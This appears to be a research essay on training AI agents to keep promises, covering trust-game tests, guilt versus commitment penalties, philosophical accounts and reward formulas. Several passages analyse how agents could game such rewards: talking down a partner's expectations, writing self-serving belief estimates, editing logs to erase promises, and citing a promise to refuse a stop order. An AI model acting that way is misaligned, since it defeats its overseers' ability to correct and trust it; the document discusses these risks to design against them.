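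An agent whose guilt costs it 60 cents for each dollar by which it disappoints A does best by paying $9 with the reliable device and $3 with the unreliable one. An agent that has promised to pay everything it can, and would lose 5 by breaking its word, pays $12 with either device.

This test should work better with AI agents than it did with people, who had to give answers for both devices side by side. An experimenter can copy an AI agent just after it makes its promise, then show one copy the reliable device and the other copy the unreliable one. Both copies have made the same promise in the same conversation, and each knows about only one device.

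Together, the tests predict a different pattern for each motive:

| Motive | Original partner or a new one with someone else's promise | New partner with or without someone else's promise | Reliable or unreliable device, after B's own promise | Reliable or unreliable device, without a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt towards anyone | No difference | Rolls more with a promise | Pays more with the reliable one | Pays more with the reliable one |
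| Guilt only after promising | Rolls more for the original | No difference | Pays more with the reliable one | No difference |
| Commitment to one's word | Rolls more for the original | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Lying cost only | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |

A lying cost deters an agent from making insincere promises but not from reneging. An experimenter can therefore identify agents with only this cost by telling some agents about the temptation before they write and others only afterwards. If the lying cost is high enough, agents that know in advance should promise less often. To test for a concern about being seen as dishonest, the experimenter can compare choices that A will learn about with choices that A won't.

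### Ruling out other explanations

An agent that merely repeats its earlier words would also show no differences in the table, but it would roll for every partner after writing "I will roll". The experimenter could check for this by quoting the same words in the agent's context as somebody else's, or by paraphrasing them. If the agent's behaviour depends on the wording rather than on who made the promise, the result is weak evidence of commitment.

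Models may also have read about these experiments during training. An agent that recognises Vanberg's game could reproduce the published results without having the motive those results suggest. Putting the tests in an ordinary business setting would be safer. For example, an agent could promise a customer a refund. The experimenter would then assign the agent either to that customer or to one who had received the same promise from another agent. If the agent favours the person it made the promise to, both here and in the trust game, recognition becomes a less likely explanation.

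The test also needs many different conversations. Detecting a difference between keeping 50% and 60% of promises takes roughly 400 independent choices in each group, which are easy to collect with AI agents. But asking a model the same question 400 times mainly shows how consistently it answers that question, not whether the difference would appear with other partners and other promises.

Finally, the experimenter should vary how much B gains by breaking the promise. An agent with a fixed κ of 5 keeps its promise when the gain is 4 and breaks it when the gain is 6, whatever A expects. For an agent with a guilt sensitivity of 0.7, the threshold depends on A's expectations, and is 5.6 when τ is 0.8 and 3.5 when τ is 0.5. Measuring these thresholds would show which motive the agent has and how strong it is. A developer needs to know both to judge whether the agent will still keep its promises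 when it could gain more by breaking them.

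## Deciding which statements bind an agent

A developer who wants to penalize broken promises needs a rule for deciding which of an agent's messages are promises and whether the agent kept them. This was easy in the trust game, where the promise was to roll and B either rolled or didn't. An agent that buys flour for a bakery or handles refunds for a shop makes less clear-cut promises, and circumstances can change before they fall due.

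### Promises, forecasts and plans

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent when a parcel will arrive, and the parcel doesn't come on Friday. Whether the agent did anything wrong depends on what it wrote in reply.

| The agent wrote | Kind of statement | The agent is at fault if |
|---|---|---|
| "It will probably arrive on Friday." | Forecast | It had no good evidence for this |
| "I plan to send it on Thursday." | Statement of intent | It had no such plan, or dropped the plan without telling a customer who was waiting |
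| "You'll have it on Friday. You can count on that." | Promise | The customer hadn't released it and it had no valid excuse |

When an agent tells a customer "I'll send the parcel on Thursday," it could be stating a plan or making a promise. A better test than the wording is whether the agent invited the customer to count on the parcel, knowing that the customer wanted to be sure of it. The agent doesn't have to say "promise", since students in the German cafeteria experiment returned their postcards about as often without the word.

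The same test applies to the Llama agents that said they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They did not break a promise, because the other diners did not want assurance that somebody would increase the bill. The test has to depend on what a listener could reasonably understand, because models from different developers seem to interpret the same announcement differently.

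If a developer penalizes only broken promises, an agent can earn more by calling everything a plan. The developer can partly fix this by also penalizing an agent that drops a plan without warning someone it knows is relying on the plan.

### Conditions and vague wording

A bakery's agent tells a supplier, "We'll pay extra if the flour arrives by Friday." If the flour doesn't arrive until Monday, the agent has neither kept nor broken its promise. A program that scored this as a kept promise would let the agent build a good record from promises whose conditions are never met.

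Sometimes a promise depends on a condition that the promisor controls. A buyer who promises to pay "once we've inspected the flour" can avoid paying by never inspecting it. Contract law in England and the United States generally stops people from using a failed condition as an excuse if they caused the failure, and a developer could apply the same rule to agents.

Vague promises raise a different problem. William Paley, an English clergyman and philosopher, illustrated it in 1785 with the story of Temures, who promised the garrison of Sebastia that if they surrendered, he would shed no blood. They surrendered, and he buried them alive. Paley concluded that a promisor is bound by what he believed the promisee understood the promise to mean. A penalty based only on whether an agent's actions matched its literal words would not penalize Temures, and training with it would reward promises like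 his. Applying Paley's rule means estimating what the supplier understood by "soon" or "a fair price", so even a commitment penalty requires some estimate of the other side's beliefs, though only of those at the time of the promise.

### Release

The person who received a promise can release the promiser from it. If A promises B that A will pay C, then B can normally release A, but C can't. After a release, the penalty for breaking the promise should be zero.

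An agent can gain from being released from a promise. In the trust game with a penalty of 5, B earns 10 by keeping its promise to roll but 14 if A releases it and it doesn't roll. Training will therefore reinforce any message that gets A to release B, including pestering and lies. A customer who writes "never mind, then" because the agent falsely claimed that refunds were impossible has not released the agent. A release should count only if the promisee gave it freely and knew the relevant facts, and silence shouldn't count.

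### Impossible promises and changed circumstances

In 1863 an English court excused the owners of a music hall from a contract to rent it out for a series of concerts, because the hall had burned down before the first one. Most people would excuse an agent in the same position if it told the other side promptly. They would be less forgiving if the agent had promised its last sack of flour to two bakeries, because it would have caused the problem itself.

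Keeping a promise can also become more expensive without becoming impossible. A supplier who promised flour at a fixed price is still bound if the market price rises by a tenth, because the buyer wanted protection against the temptation that such a rise creates. If the gain from breaking a promise counted as a changed circumstance, promises would never bind anyone who stood to gain by breaking them. An emergency can excuse a broken promise, so someone who misses lunch with a friend to take an injured stranger to hospital owes the friend only an explanation.

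An agent can exploit any excuse the developer allows for breaking a promise. In the experiment at the University of East Anglia, people broke their promises about twice as often when they could let their partner blame the computer. An agent that judges its own excuses will have the same opportunity, and training will reward it for judging them generously. The developer should have a separate program or person with access to the facts judge the excuses, and should accept only events that the agent neither caused nor could have foreseen.

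### Promises to do wrong

Suppose two sellers promise each other to charge at least $10 for a product they would otherwise sell for $7. American law treats such price-fixing as a crime, and European Union law makes the agreement void. Yet a fixed penalty for breaking one's word would make the sellers more likely to keep the agreement, and so would guilt aversion, because each seller expects the other to keep the price up. Neither penalty accounts for the customers who pay the extra $3. AI agents in simulated businesses have made price agreements and broken them, and a developer shouldn't want training to make agents keep such agreements.

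Removing the penalty for breaking such promises isn't enough, because the agent could then use them to mislead a rival. It could promise to keep its price at $10, wait for the rival to raise its own price, and then undercut it. Training should instead penalize the agent for making the agreement.

Philosophers disagree about whether a promise to do wrong has no force or has force that the wrong outweighs. The difference matters little between price-fixers, who owe each other nothing, but it matters more when the promisee is innocent. An agent might promise a customer a list of contacts and then learn that the list is confidential. It shouldn't send the list, but it should tell the customer that it won't and perhaps offer something else.

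### Three accounts of why promises bind

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), derived the duty to keep a promise from the assurance it gives. Suppose someone wants to be sure that you will do something, you deliberately lead them to expect it in order to give them that assurance, and you both know this. On Scanlon's account, you must then do it unless they release you or you have some special justification. This duty applies even if they have lost nothing by relying on you.

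The most discussed objection is that this is circular. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argued in 2003 that a promise can assure a stranger only if the stranger thinks you have a reason to keep it. If that reason is the duty to keep promises, and the duty arises only once the stranger feels assured, then the stranger has no grounds to feel assured in the first place. Guilt aversion is circular in the same way in the trust game.

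The practice view traces the duty to keep a promise to a shared convention. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), imagined two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain from the other's help, but whoever helps first can't be sure the other will return the favour. Hume thought that people invented promising to solve this problem, and that a promise would make no sense without the convention. In 1955, John Rawls compared the practice to baseball. A promisor can't set a promise aside just because doing so would be best on the whole, as a batter can't ask for a fourth strike for that reason. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls added that people who accept the benefits of a just practice must do their part in it.

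Scanlon objected that if breaking a promise is wrong because it free-rides on a useful practice, everyone who upholds the practice has the same complaint, whereas we normally think the promisee has a special one. The students in Vanberg's experiment behaved as if they agreed with Scanlon, favouring the partner they had made the promise to. Basing the wrong on a shared practice is also harder for AI agents, because two agents from different developers may have no common practice to uphold.

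Seana Shiffrin, in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism* (2008), argued that a promisor transfers a right to decide. Before I promise to help you move house on Saturday, I may help or not as I choose. Afterwards, you hold the right to decide that I won't help. This explains why you can release me, since you are handing the right back. It also explains why price-fixers aren't bound by their promises to each other, since neither had a right to fix prices and so couldn't transfer one.

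The view that a promise transfers a right works less well for promises to do what one must do anyway. A shop that owes a refund by law has no right to refuse it, so it has nothing to transfer. Yet if the shop also promised the refund and never pays, the customer seems to have an extra ground for complaint. Shiffrin discussed these redundant promises in a later paper.

### A promise that nobody remembers

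The bakery's agent promises a supplier a report on a new kind of flour by the end of the month. Writing the report will cost the bakery 4, and the supplier values it at 10. The supplier makes no plans around the report and soon forgets the promise. Nobody at the bakery remembers it either, and the only record of it is in the agent's log.

Suppose the agent has a guilt sensitivity γ of 0.7. On the day of the promise, it estimates that the supplier sees an 80% chance of getting the report, so τ is 0.8. The penalty for not writing the report is then 10 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 5.6, which outweighs the effort of writing it. By the end of the month, τ is 0, so there is no penalty and the agent doesn't write the report. An agent with a fixed penalty κ of 5 for breaking its word still writes it.

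All three philosophical accounts support the fixed penalty in this case. The supplier received the assurance that Scanlon describes and never consented to losing it. The ordinary practice of promising makes no exception for promises that the promisee forgets, and on Shiffrin's view the supplier still holds the right. A guilt penalty is therefore not a version of Scanlon's theory, although both concern expectations. Scanlon's duty arises from an expectation that the promisor created and lasts until the promisee releases the promisor, while the guilt penalty rises and falls with the expectation.

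Writing a report that nobody wants would still be a waste, so it makes sense for the agent to ask whether the supplier wants it. The fixed cost encourages the agent to ask, because being released from the promise would save it 4. But asking would also remind the supplier of the promise and raise τ again, so the guilt penalty discourages it.

A developer could fix that by freezing τ at its value on the day of the promise, but the penalty would still be zero if the supplier had never believed the agent. Scanlon's principle doesn't apply there either, since the promise gave no assurance, but on Shiffrin's view a supplier who accepted the promise while doubting it still has the right to the report. The fixed cost relies on the log, and an agent that can edit the log can erase its promises, so the developer should keep it out of the agent's reach.

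### When the agent's employer objects

Now suppose the shop's agent has promised a customer a refund, and the manager tells it not to pay. If the manager had authorized the agent to offer refunds, the shop made the promise through the agent, and the manager can't cancel it any more than a promise the manager made in person. The manager has a better case for refusing if the agent exceeded its authority, but the customer couldn't have known it had. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

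This doesn't mean the agent should pay the customer against orders. An agent that put its promises above its instructions could use them to escape control. For example, it could promise another agent to finish a task whatever happens, then refuse an order to stop because stopping would break the promise. A safer design lets the agent promise only what its employer has authorized. If a conflict still arises, the agent can tell the manager that the shop made a promise and refuse to deceive the customer, but let the manager decide whether to pay.

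### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes Claude's principals, the people it acts for, from everyone else in a conversation. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. It should keep the same core values when dealing with other AI agents, but may treat them with suspicion if they become adversarial.

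The constitution also lists keeping commitments among the basic values that most people share, but it doesn't define a commitment or explain when one lapses. Anthropic wants Claude to follow a business's instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, and to give the business less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm rises. An order to join a price-fixing pact fails this test because joining would break the law. A shop's order to withhold a promised refund is harder to judge. The shop may have a legitimate reason, and the guidance on instructions doesn't settle how much the earlier promise should count against the order.

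OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, organizes the guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of these values is specifically about promises. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care includes following social and professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. Keeping promises is a social norm, so a model could infer that it should keep them, but it would have to work out for itself when a promise is binding and what excuses breaking one.

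The previous version had a more detailed rule, which told models not to mislead users, developers or third parties by default (OpenAI, 2025). Explicit instructions could override the rule, but implicit ones could not. If a manager told the agent to maximize sales, that would not permit false promises, but an order to promise refunds that the shop would never pay might. OpenAI warned, however, that using a model to mislead others may violate its usage policies. The rule also covered deliberate omissions, but defined them by what the user would want to know, so a supplier dealing with the agent had less protection than a user if the agent changed its plans and kept quiet.

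The 2026 revision seems to have kept this structure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the ranking of instructions was fundamentally unchanged and that users could still explicitly override user-level principles, which had included the rule against lying. Mowshowitz also noted a new ban on using delegation to get around restrictions, which should stop an agent from having another agent make a false promise that the first is not allowed to make. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

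Neither Anthropic's guidance on negotiation nor OpenAI's 2025 rule against lying mentions promises. Both count against making a promise the agent doesn't intend to keep, as a penalty for lying would, but they don't clearly count against breaking a promise.

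## Guilt as a penalty in the reward of learning agents

A developer can build guilt into the reward that trains an agent, instead of describing good behaviour in a document. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, using small learners that hunted together in simple games. The learners had no language and made no promises. Each one estimated what its partner expected to earn, and lost reward if the partner got less.

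### One update with the trust game's numbers

The agent holds beliefs about how likely its partner is to cooperate and how likely the partner thinks the agent is to cooperate. The second belief is τ in the trust game. After each game, the agent does four things.

1. It works out what a selfish partner with that expectation would have done and compares this with what the partner did. A correct prediction raises the agent's confidence *c* in this reasoning, and a wrong one lowers it.
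2. It updates both beliefs. The new τ is (1 − *c*) times the old one, plus *c* if the agent has just cooperated.
3. It computes φ, the payoff the partner expects, by averaging the partner's possible payoffs over the two beliefs.
4. It learns from the reward

$$r_i^* = r_i - \theta\,\max\{0,\ \phi - r_j\},$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are what the agent and its partner earned, and θ is the guilt sensitivity that the trust game's formula called γ.

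As an example, this agent plays as B with θ = 0.7, τ = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5. A has gone in, as a selfish A with that expectation would, so *c* rises to 0.6 if the agent moves it a fifth of the way towards 1. If B doesn't roll, τ falls to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and φ is 3.2. The penalty is then 2.24, which leaves B with 11.76. This is more than the 10 it would have earned by rolling, so B learns to break its promises.

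This happens because B's breach lowers τ before B computes the penalty. If B used the τ it had when it chose, the penalty would be 5.6, and not rolling would be worth only 8.4. Updating τ first also assumes that the partner sees the breach. This was true in the games Nguyen and colleagues used, where both agents learn whether the other cooperated, but in the trust game the die hides B's choice.

B can also be penalized for bad luck. If B rolls and the die comes up 1, τ rises to 0.92 but A gets nothing, so B gets a penalty of 6.44 even though it kept its promise. This didn't happen in the hunting games, where each pair of choices had a fixed payoff. In the trust game, the designer should compare φ with the average of 10 that A gets from a roll.

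### What the hunting games tested

In one of the stag hunts, two agents earn 40 each if both hunt stag and 20 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that agent gets nothing and the other gets 30. Selfish agents can settle on either animal, since each does best by matching the other.

Guilt can remove the worse outcome, in which both agents hunt hares. Suppose an agent's partner is hunting hares and expects to earn 25. If the agent hunts hares too, the partner gets 20, which is 5 less than it expected, so the agent's reward is 20 − 5θ, where θ is the weight on guilt. If the agent hunts stag alone, it earns nothing but feels no guilt, because the partner gets 30. The agent therefore prefers the stag if θ is above 4. If the partner expects 30 or more, a θ above 2 is enough. But if the partner expects 20 or less, no θ is large enough, because the partner gets at least what it expected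 when both hunt hares.

Nguyen and colleagues set θ to 200 in this game, so an expectation just above 20 was enough. An agent with that θ would give up 200 points to spare its partner a loss of one point. In the trust game, by contrast, a B who thinks A is fairly trusting needs a γ of only about 0.5 to roll. After 500 rounds, the agents hunted stag from a wider range of starting beliefs than guilt-averse agents that never updated τ. The difference was largest when both players were initially unlikely to cooperate.

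In a second experiment, on a four-by-four grid, agents could catch a stag by reaching it together or catch a hare alone. Selfish agents didn't learn to cooperate, whether they started near the stag or near the hares. Agents with any of three social rewards did. All three kinds learned about equally well when they started near the stag. When they started near the hares, agents with the full guilt model learned fastest, followed by those with guilt but no belief updates, and then those with inequity aversion. In a larger game, agents built to explore also learned to attack a beast together sooner when guilt was added.

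Inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal earnings, doesn't depend on beliefs. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) subtracted one term from an agent's reward when it earned more than others, which they likened to guilt, and another when it earned less, which they likened to envy. In the trust game, if B loses β for each dollar it earns more than A, it gets a reward of 14 − 14β by not rolling. B therefore rolls if β is above 2/7, whatever A expects and whether or not B promised anything.

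The hunting games are a poor test of promise-keeping. An agent that has promised to hunt stag earns 40 by keeping its promise if its partner also hunts stag, and only 30 by breaking it. The results show that guilt can help learners find the better of two stable outcomes, but not that it would make them keep a promise when breaking it would earn more reward.

### When guilt spreads in a population

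The hunter that goes after the stag alone so that its partner can earn 30 is easy to exploit, which matters if companies copy the agents that earn the most. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) studies this kind of selection in a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Each pair plays ten rounds, and agents tend to copy those that earn more.

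In this model, guilt is a penalty for having defected and does not depend on expectations. Some guilt-prone agents defect in the first round, lose *q* from their payoff, and then cooperate, while others lose *q* but keep defecting. Some agents incur the penalty whether or not their partner does. Others incur it only if their partner does too, and lose a further *s* to find out.

When an agent with the first kind of guilt meets a defector that never feels guilt, both earn nothing in the first round. The guilty agent then cooperates nine times and ends up with −9 − *q*, while the defector ends up with 18. An agent with the second kind of guilt notices that the defector feels none, so it keeps defecting and loses only the points it gives up to find this out. When two agents of the second kind meet, they both repent and earn 9 − *q* − *s* each.

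Cimpeanu and colleagues derived when this conditional guilt has the advantage, meaning that it is more likely to take over a large population of a rival type than the reverse. Against defectors without guilt, it needs

$$q + 11s < 9.$$

Against agents that feel guilty and keep defecting, the guilt penalty *q* also has to exceed the payoff lost by cooperating, which is 1, because a smaller penalty doesn't change behaviour.

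Stronger guilt isn't always better, though. In simulated populations of 100 agents where any two could meet, conditional guilt was most common when *q* was about 1. With a larger *q*, agents that always cooperate, and so never lose payoff to guilt, tended to replace those with conditional guilt, and defectors then exploited them. A similar cycle occurs when *s* is positive, so that checking a partner lowers an agent's payoff. Agents that don't check do better than those that do, defectors then take over, and conditional guilt can return.

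Unconditional guilt survived better when agents met only their neighbours in a network, because guilt-prone agents formed clusters that partly protected them from defectors. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, the 2025 journal version, reports the same pattern. An agent that deals with strangers across the internet may have little such protection.

### Can an agent tell whether its partner feels guilty?

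Conditional guilt works only if agents can recognize guilt in others. An apology is an obvious sign, but it is easy to fake. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) discusses models in which guilt can evolve if apologizing requires a sacrifice, although the sacrifice also hurts those who feel guilty. If expressions of guilt are even slightly trustworthy, a much smaller sacrifice is enough.

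Apologies from language models are an unreliable sign of later cooperation. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, gave each a chance to apologize, and then asked both to choose again. When only one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 had defected, that copy cooperated next in about 73% of cases if it apologized and 41% if it didn't. But when both copies of Mistral Large 3 had defected, a copy cooperated next in 49% of cases if it apologized and 94% if it didn't. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologized for defecting and nearly always cooperated afterwards.

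An agent whose guilt depended on its partner's apologies would therefore do well with some models and badly with others. In one condition, both Mistral agents apologized in all 30 trials after one of them had defected, and all 30 trials ended with both defecting. Because the agents chose whether to apologize, the experiment shows what behavior apologies predict but can't establish whether they cause it.

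### Lowering expectations instead of keeping the promise

If the penalty depends on what A currently expects, B wants A to expect a roll before going in, because otherwise A stays out, but to expect as little as possible afterwards. Suppose B promises to roll, A goes in with a τ of 0.8, and B then writes, "Don't get your hopes up." If this lowers τ to 0.3, the penalty for not rolling falls from 5.6 to 2.1, which leaves B with 11.9. Training would reinforce both the promise and the later discouragement, although the second message doesn't reduce A's loss.

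A developer can't simply forbid such messages, because the same warning is useful if it comes before A decides, when A can still stay out and keep the 5.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines a system as having an incentive to steer its reward towards a particular form if its best policy makes that form the most likely final one and leaving things alone would not. B has such an incentive here, because its best policy leads to a reward with little guilt in it, while leaving A's expectations alone would keep the guilt high.

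B can make the penalty disappear without writing anything, because partners who see it break enough promises stop expecting it to keep them. Nguyen and colleagues noted a version of this problem, in which agents that start with low expectations of each other have to raise them during training before guilt can help.

An agent could also change its estimate of A's expectations without changing the expectations themselves. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that if an agent's reward depends on its beliefs, it may be able to game the reward by adopting beliefs that the reward function interprets incorrectly. The hunting agents had little opportunity to do this because a fixed rule updated their beliefs, but a language model that writes its own estimate has more. If writing "the customer probably isn't expecting a refund" lowers the penalty, training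 will make such sentences more common.

A fixed reference point avoids both forms of manipulation. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) trained agents to choose between a sure payoff and a lottery for themselves and a partner. If an agent chose the lottery and the partner got less than the lottery's average payout, the agent lost *w* times the difference. The agent could not change that average. But it was still penalized for bad luck, and the penalty did not depend on what it had told its partner.

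Mehta and Shah also tried setting the size of the penalty from human data instead of choosing it by hand. They used data from 40 people who had made similar choices and rated their happiness from 0 to 100. A partner's bad result lowered people's happiness by 1.118 points more when they had made the choice than when the partner had. Agents trained with a *w* of 1.118 chose the sure payoff 45.9% of the time, close to the 48.4% for people. With a *w* of 1, 0.5 and 0, the figures were 39.8%, 15.0% and 10.1%.

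This is weak support for taking the number from human data. The number's standard error was 7.39, so the true difference could easily be zero or negative. It also measures happiness points per bad result, whereas *w* is a penalty per unit of lost payoff, so there is no reason the same number should suit both. The agents became more careful as *w* rose, and another value chosen by hand might have matched people just as well. Each value of *w* had only one training run.

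### Getting the estimate right

If B's guilt does depend on A's expectations, errors in estimating them can change whether B keeps its promise. A B with a θ of 0.7 that estimates τ at 0.5 when it is really 0.8 breaks a promise it would have kept with a correct estimate. Overestimates are also a problem, because a partner who knows how B works can exaggerate its own expectations.

Later systems have given language models explicit estimates of what others think, though for purposes other than guilt. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built agents that reason to different depths. The simplest doesn't model its partner, the next predicts the partner's action, and the third also considers what the partner predicts about it. In one game, two agents each earned 5 points per round if they chose different options and nothing if they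 chose the same one. When their depths differed by one level, they earned the maximum of 75. The other combinations earned nothing if the agents could see only the previous round, because their choices always matched.

Reasoning more deeply about the partner is therefore not always better. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent tracked which depth of reasoning had best predicted its partner so far and used that depth. Their agents had nothing to gain by misjudging each other because they shared a single reward, but an agent with a guilt penalty does have something to gain by misjudging its partner.

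How the developer rewards the estimate therefore matters. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, trained a model to write down mental states between turns of a conversation, choosing those most useful for reaching its goals. If one of those goals were to avoid a guilt penalty, the most useful estimate would be that the partner expects nothing. *MindPower* (2025) trained an embodied agent to reason about a person's beliefs, including second-order ones, and used reference answers to compute its reward, which is closer to what a guilt penalty requires. It would be safer to have a separate model estimate τ, train it only to match what partners say they expect, and keep the agent's reward out of its training.

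### Making the penalty depend on a promise

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't turn the formula into a rule about promises, because it penalizes any disappointment. The conditional guilt formula of Ederer and Stremitzer handles this with its switch μ, and they argued that guilt applies only to expectations that the promise supports. A designer can add both ideas to the learning agent's reward:

$$r_i^* = r_i - \mu\,\theta\,\max\{0,\ \min(\phi_0, v) - \bar r_j\}.$$

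Here μ is 1 only if the agent has made this partner a binding promise and the partner hasn't released it. The term $\phi_0$ is the payoff the partner expected just after the promise, and *v* is the partner's average payoff if the agent keeps the promise. The partner's average payoff from the agent's actual choice is $\bar r_j$, which leaves out luck. If a shop promises a $10 voucher and the customer expects $50, the guilt penalty counts only the $10.

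The table compares this with a penalty based on current expectations and actual payoffs, again with θ = 0.7. B gains 4 by not rolling, so only a penalty above 4 deters B.

| What happens after A goes in | Penalty from current expectations | Penalty tied to the promise |
|---|---|---|
| B promised, τ is 0.8, and B doesn't roll | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| The same, but B first talks τ down to 0.3 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
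| B promised and rolls, but the die comes up 1 | 5.6 | 0 |
| B promised nothing, τ is 0.6, and B doesn't roll | 4.2 | 0 |
| B promised, but τ was only ever 0.55, and B doesn't roll | 3.85 | 3.85 |

The new penalty no longer punishes B for bad luck, and B can't reduce it by discouraging A later. But B still breaks promises that A only half believes. B can also weaken $\phi_0$ from the start by hedging the promise, though A is then more likely to stay out.

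The new penalty does worse than ordinary guilt in the fourth row. Ordinary guilt would have made B roll for an A who trusted it without a promise, while the new penalty leaves B free to take the money. Mischkowski and colleagues found that a seller's expectations mattered somewhat to people even without a promise, so a designer who wants the agent to resemble people could set μ to a fraction instead of 0 when there is no promise.

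The guilt penalty also grows with the partner's loss but not with the agent's own gain, so it doesn't always keep pace with the temptation to break a promise. If every payoff in the trust game were ten times larger, B would gain 40 by not rolling, but the penalty would rise from 5.6 to 56 and still deter B. A fixed penalty of 5 for breaking a promise would not. If only B's payoff for not rolling rose, from 14 to 20, B's gain would rise to 10 while the guilt penalty stayed at 5.6, too small to deter B.

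Freezing the expectation also makes the agent less like the students in Ederer and Stremitzer's experiment, who paid slightly less after a promise when the device was unreliable. An agent with the frozen penalty would pay the same with either device, as would someone who cared only about keeping their word. Training such an agent in the trust game, where breaking a promise is profitable, would test the formula in a way the stag hunts could not.

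## Fine-tuning language models to act on a rule against breaking faith

Unlike a guilt penalty, a rule against breaking faith can be applied using a record of what the agent said and did. To fine-tune a model, which means to further train one that can already write, a developer can reward or penalize its actions or train it to reproduce worked examples of the right choice. No published study appears to have used either method to make a model keep its own promises. The closest experiments train models for cooperation, honesty, or consistency between their stated rules and their behaviour.

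### Penalizing a betrayal

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, took the reward route with Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters. It played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One of their rewards ignored the game's payoffs and penalized only defecting (D) against a partner who had cooperated (C) in the round before:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\xi & \text{if the agent plays D and the partner's last move was C} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \xi = 3.$$

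They called this reward deontological because it judges an act by a rule, not by its results. Another version added the penalty to the payoffs. A utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs.

Training lasted 1,000 episodes and used PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the model. When rewarded only with payoffs, the model learned to defect. In some runs, Tennant and colleagues used payoffs for the first 500 episodes and a moral reward for the rest, and the model unlearned its selfish strategy. A developer who wants to correct an agent already trained for results would be in a similar position.

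However, the reward discourages the first betrayal but gives the agent no reason to start cooperating again afterward. Suppose the partner plays tit for tat, copying the agent's previous move. An agent that starts defecting loses 3 in each of the first two rounds, because the partner takes a round to retaliate. From then on both defect, and the agent receives no further penalty.

Some of the moral strategies carried over to four other two-player games, including the stag hunt. But the model's choices depended partly on the order of the two action labels, and it played almost at random when the prompt left out the payoffs. So it had learned something about the prompt format as well as about betrayal.

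Later training has produced agents that cooperate more selectively. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), agents built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 cooperated with copies of themselves and with an agent that always cooperated, but defected against one that always defected. This protects them from exploitation, but they are still responding to their partner's conduct, as in the experiment by Tennant and colleagues. Neither kind of training rewards an agent for doing what it said it would do.

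### Tying the penalty to the agent's own words

Turning the rule into one about promises means replacing the partner's last move with the agent's own announcement. If $\hat a_i$ is the action that agent $i$ announced and $a_i$ the action it takes, an announcement-consistency reward is

$$r_i^* = r_i - \mu\,\kappa\,\mathbf{1}\{a_i \neq \hat a_i\}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the ordinary reward, κ is the fixed penalty for breaking a promise, and the switch μ is 1 only while a binding promise is in force.

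The invented figures from the trust game, where A goes in 90% of the time after a promise and 40% of the time without one, show what such a reward would teach B:

| B's habit | Average with no penalty | With κ = 3 | With κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, then don't roll | 13.1 | 10.4 | 8.6 |
| Promise, then roll | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| No promise, don't roll | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| No promise, roll | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

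With κ = 5, keeping promises becomes the best habit, but it beats saying nothing and taking the money by only 0.9. Raising κ further doesn't widen that gap, because B never incurs κ if it stays silent.

The developer can remove the option of silence from part of the training. The bargaining experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues ranked 16 attempts at the same scenario against one another. If all 16 start from a conversation in which B has already promised and A has gone in, they differ only in whether B rolls. With a large enough κ, the attempts in which B rolls rank highest, and training makes rolling more likely.

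Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained a model in much the same way, though not on promises. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to describe how it handles a certain kind of request, such as one that encourages discrimination, and separately gave it a request of that kind. A jury of language models scored how well the response matched the description. In behaviour training, they held the description fixed and rewarded responses that matched it. The model's failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, and it refused few additional harmless ones.

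They also ran the training in the other direction, holding the behaviour fixed and rewarding descriptions that predicted it. After training, a separate model that read these descriptions predicted refusals correctly 92% of the time, up from 36%. Both directions make a model consistent, but a model that learns to write "I sometimes comply" instead of "I refuse" has become more predictable without becoming safer. Similarly, a B that learned to announce "I won't roll", and then didn't, would never break its word. A promise reward can teach B to do what it promised or to promise only what it would do anyway, depending on whether the update changes the later action, the words of the promise, or both.

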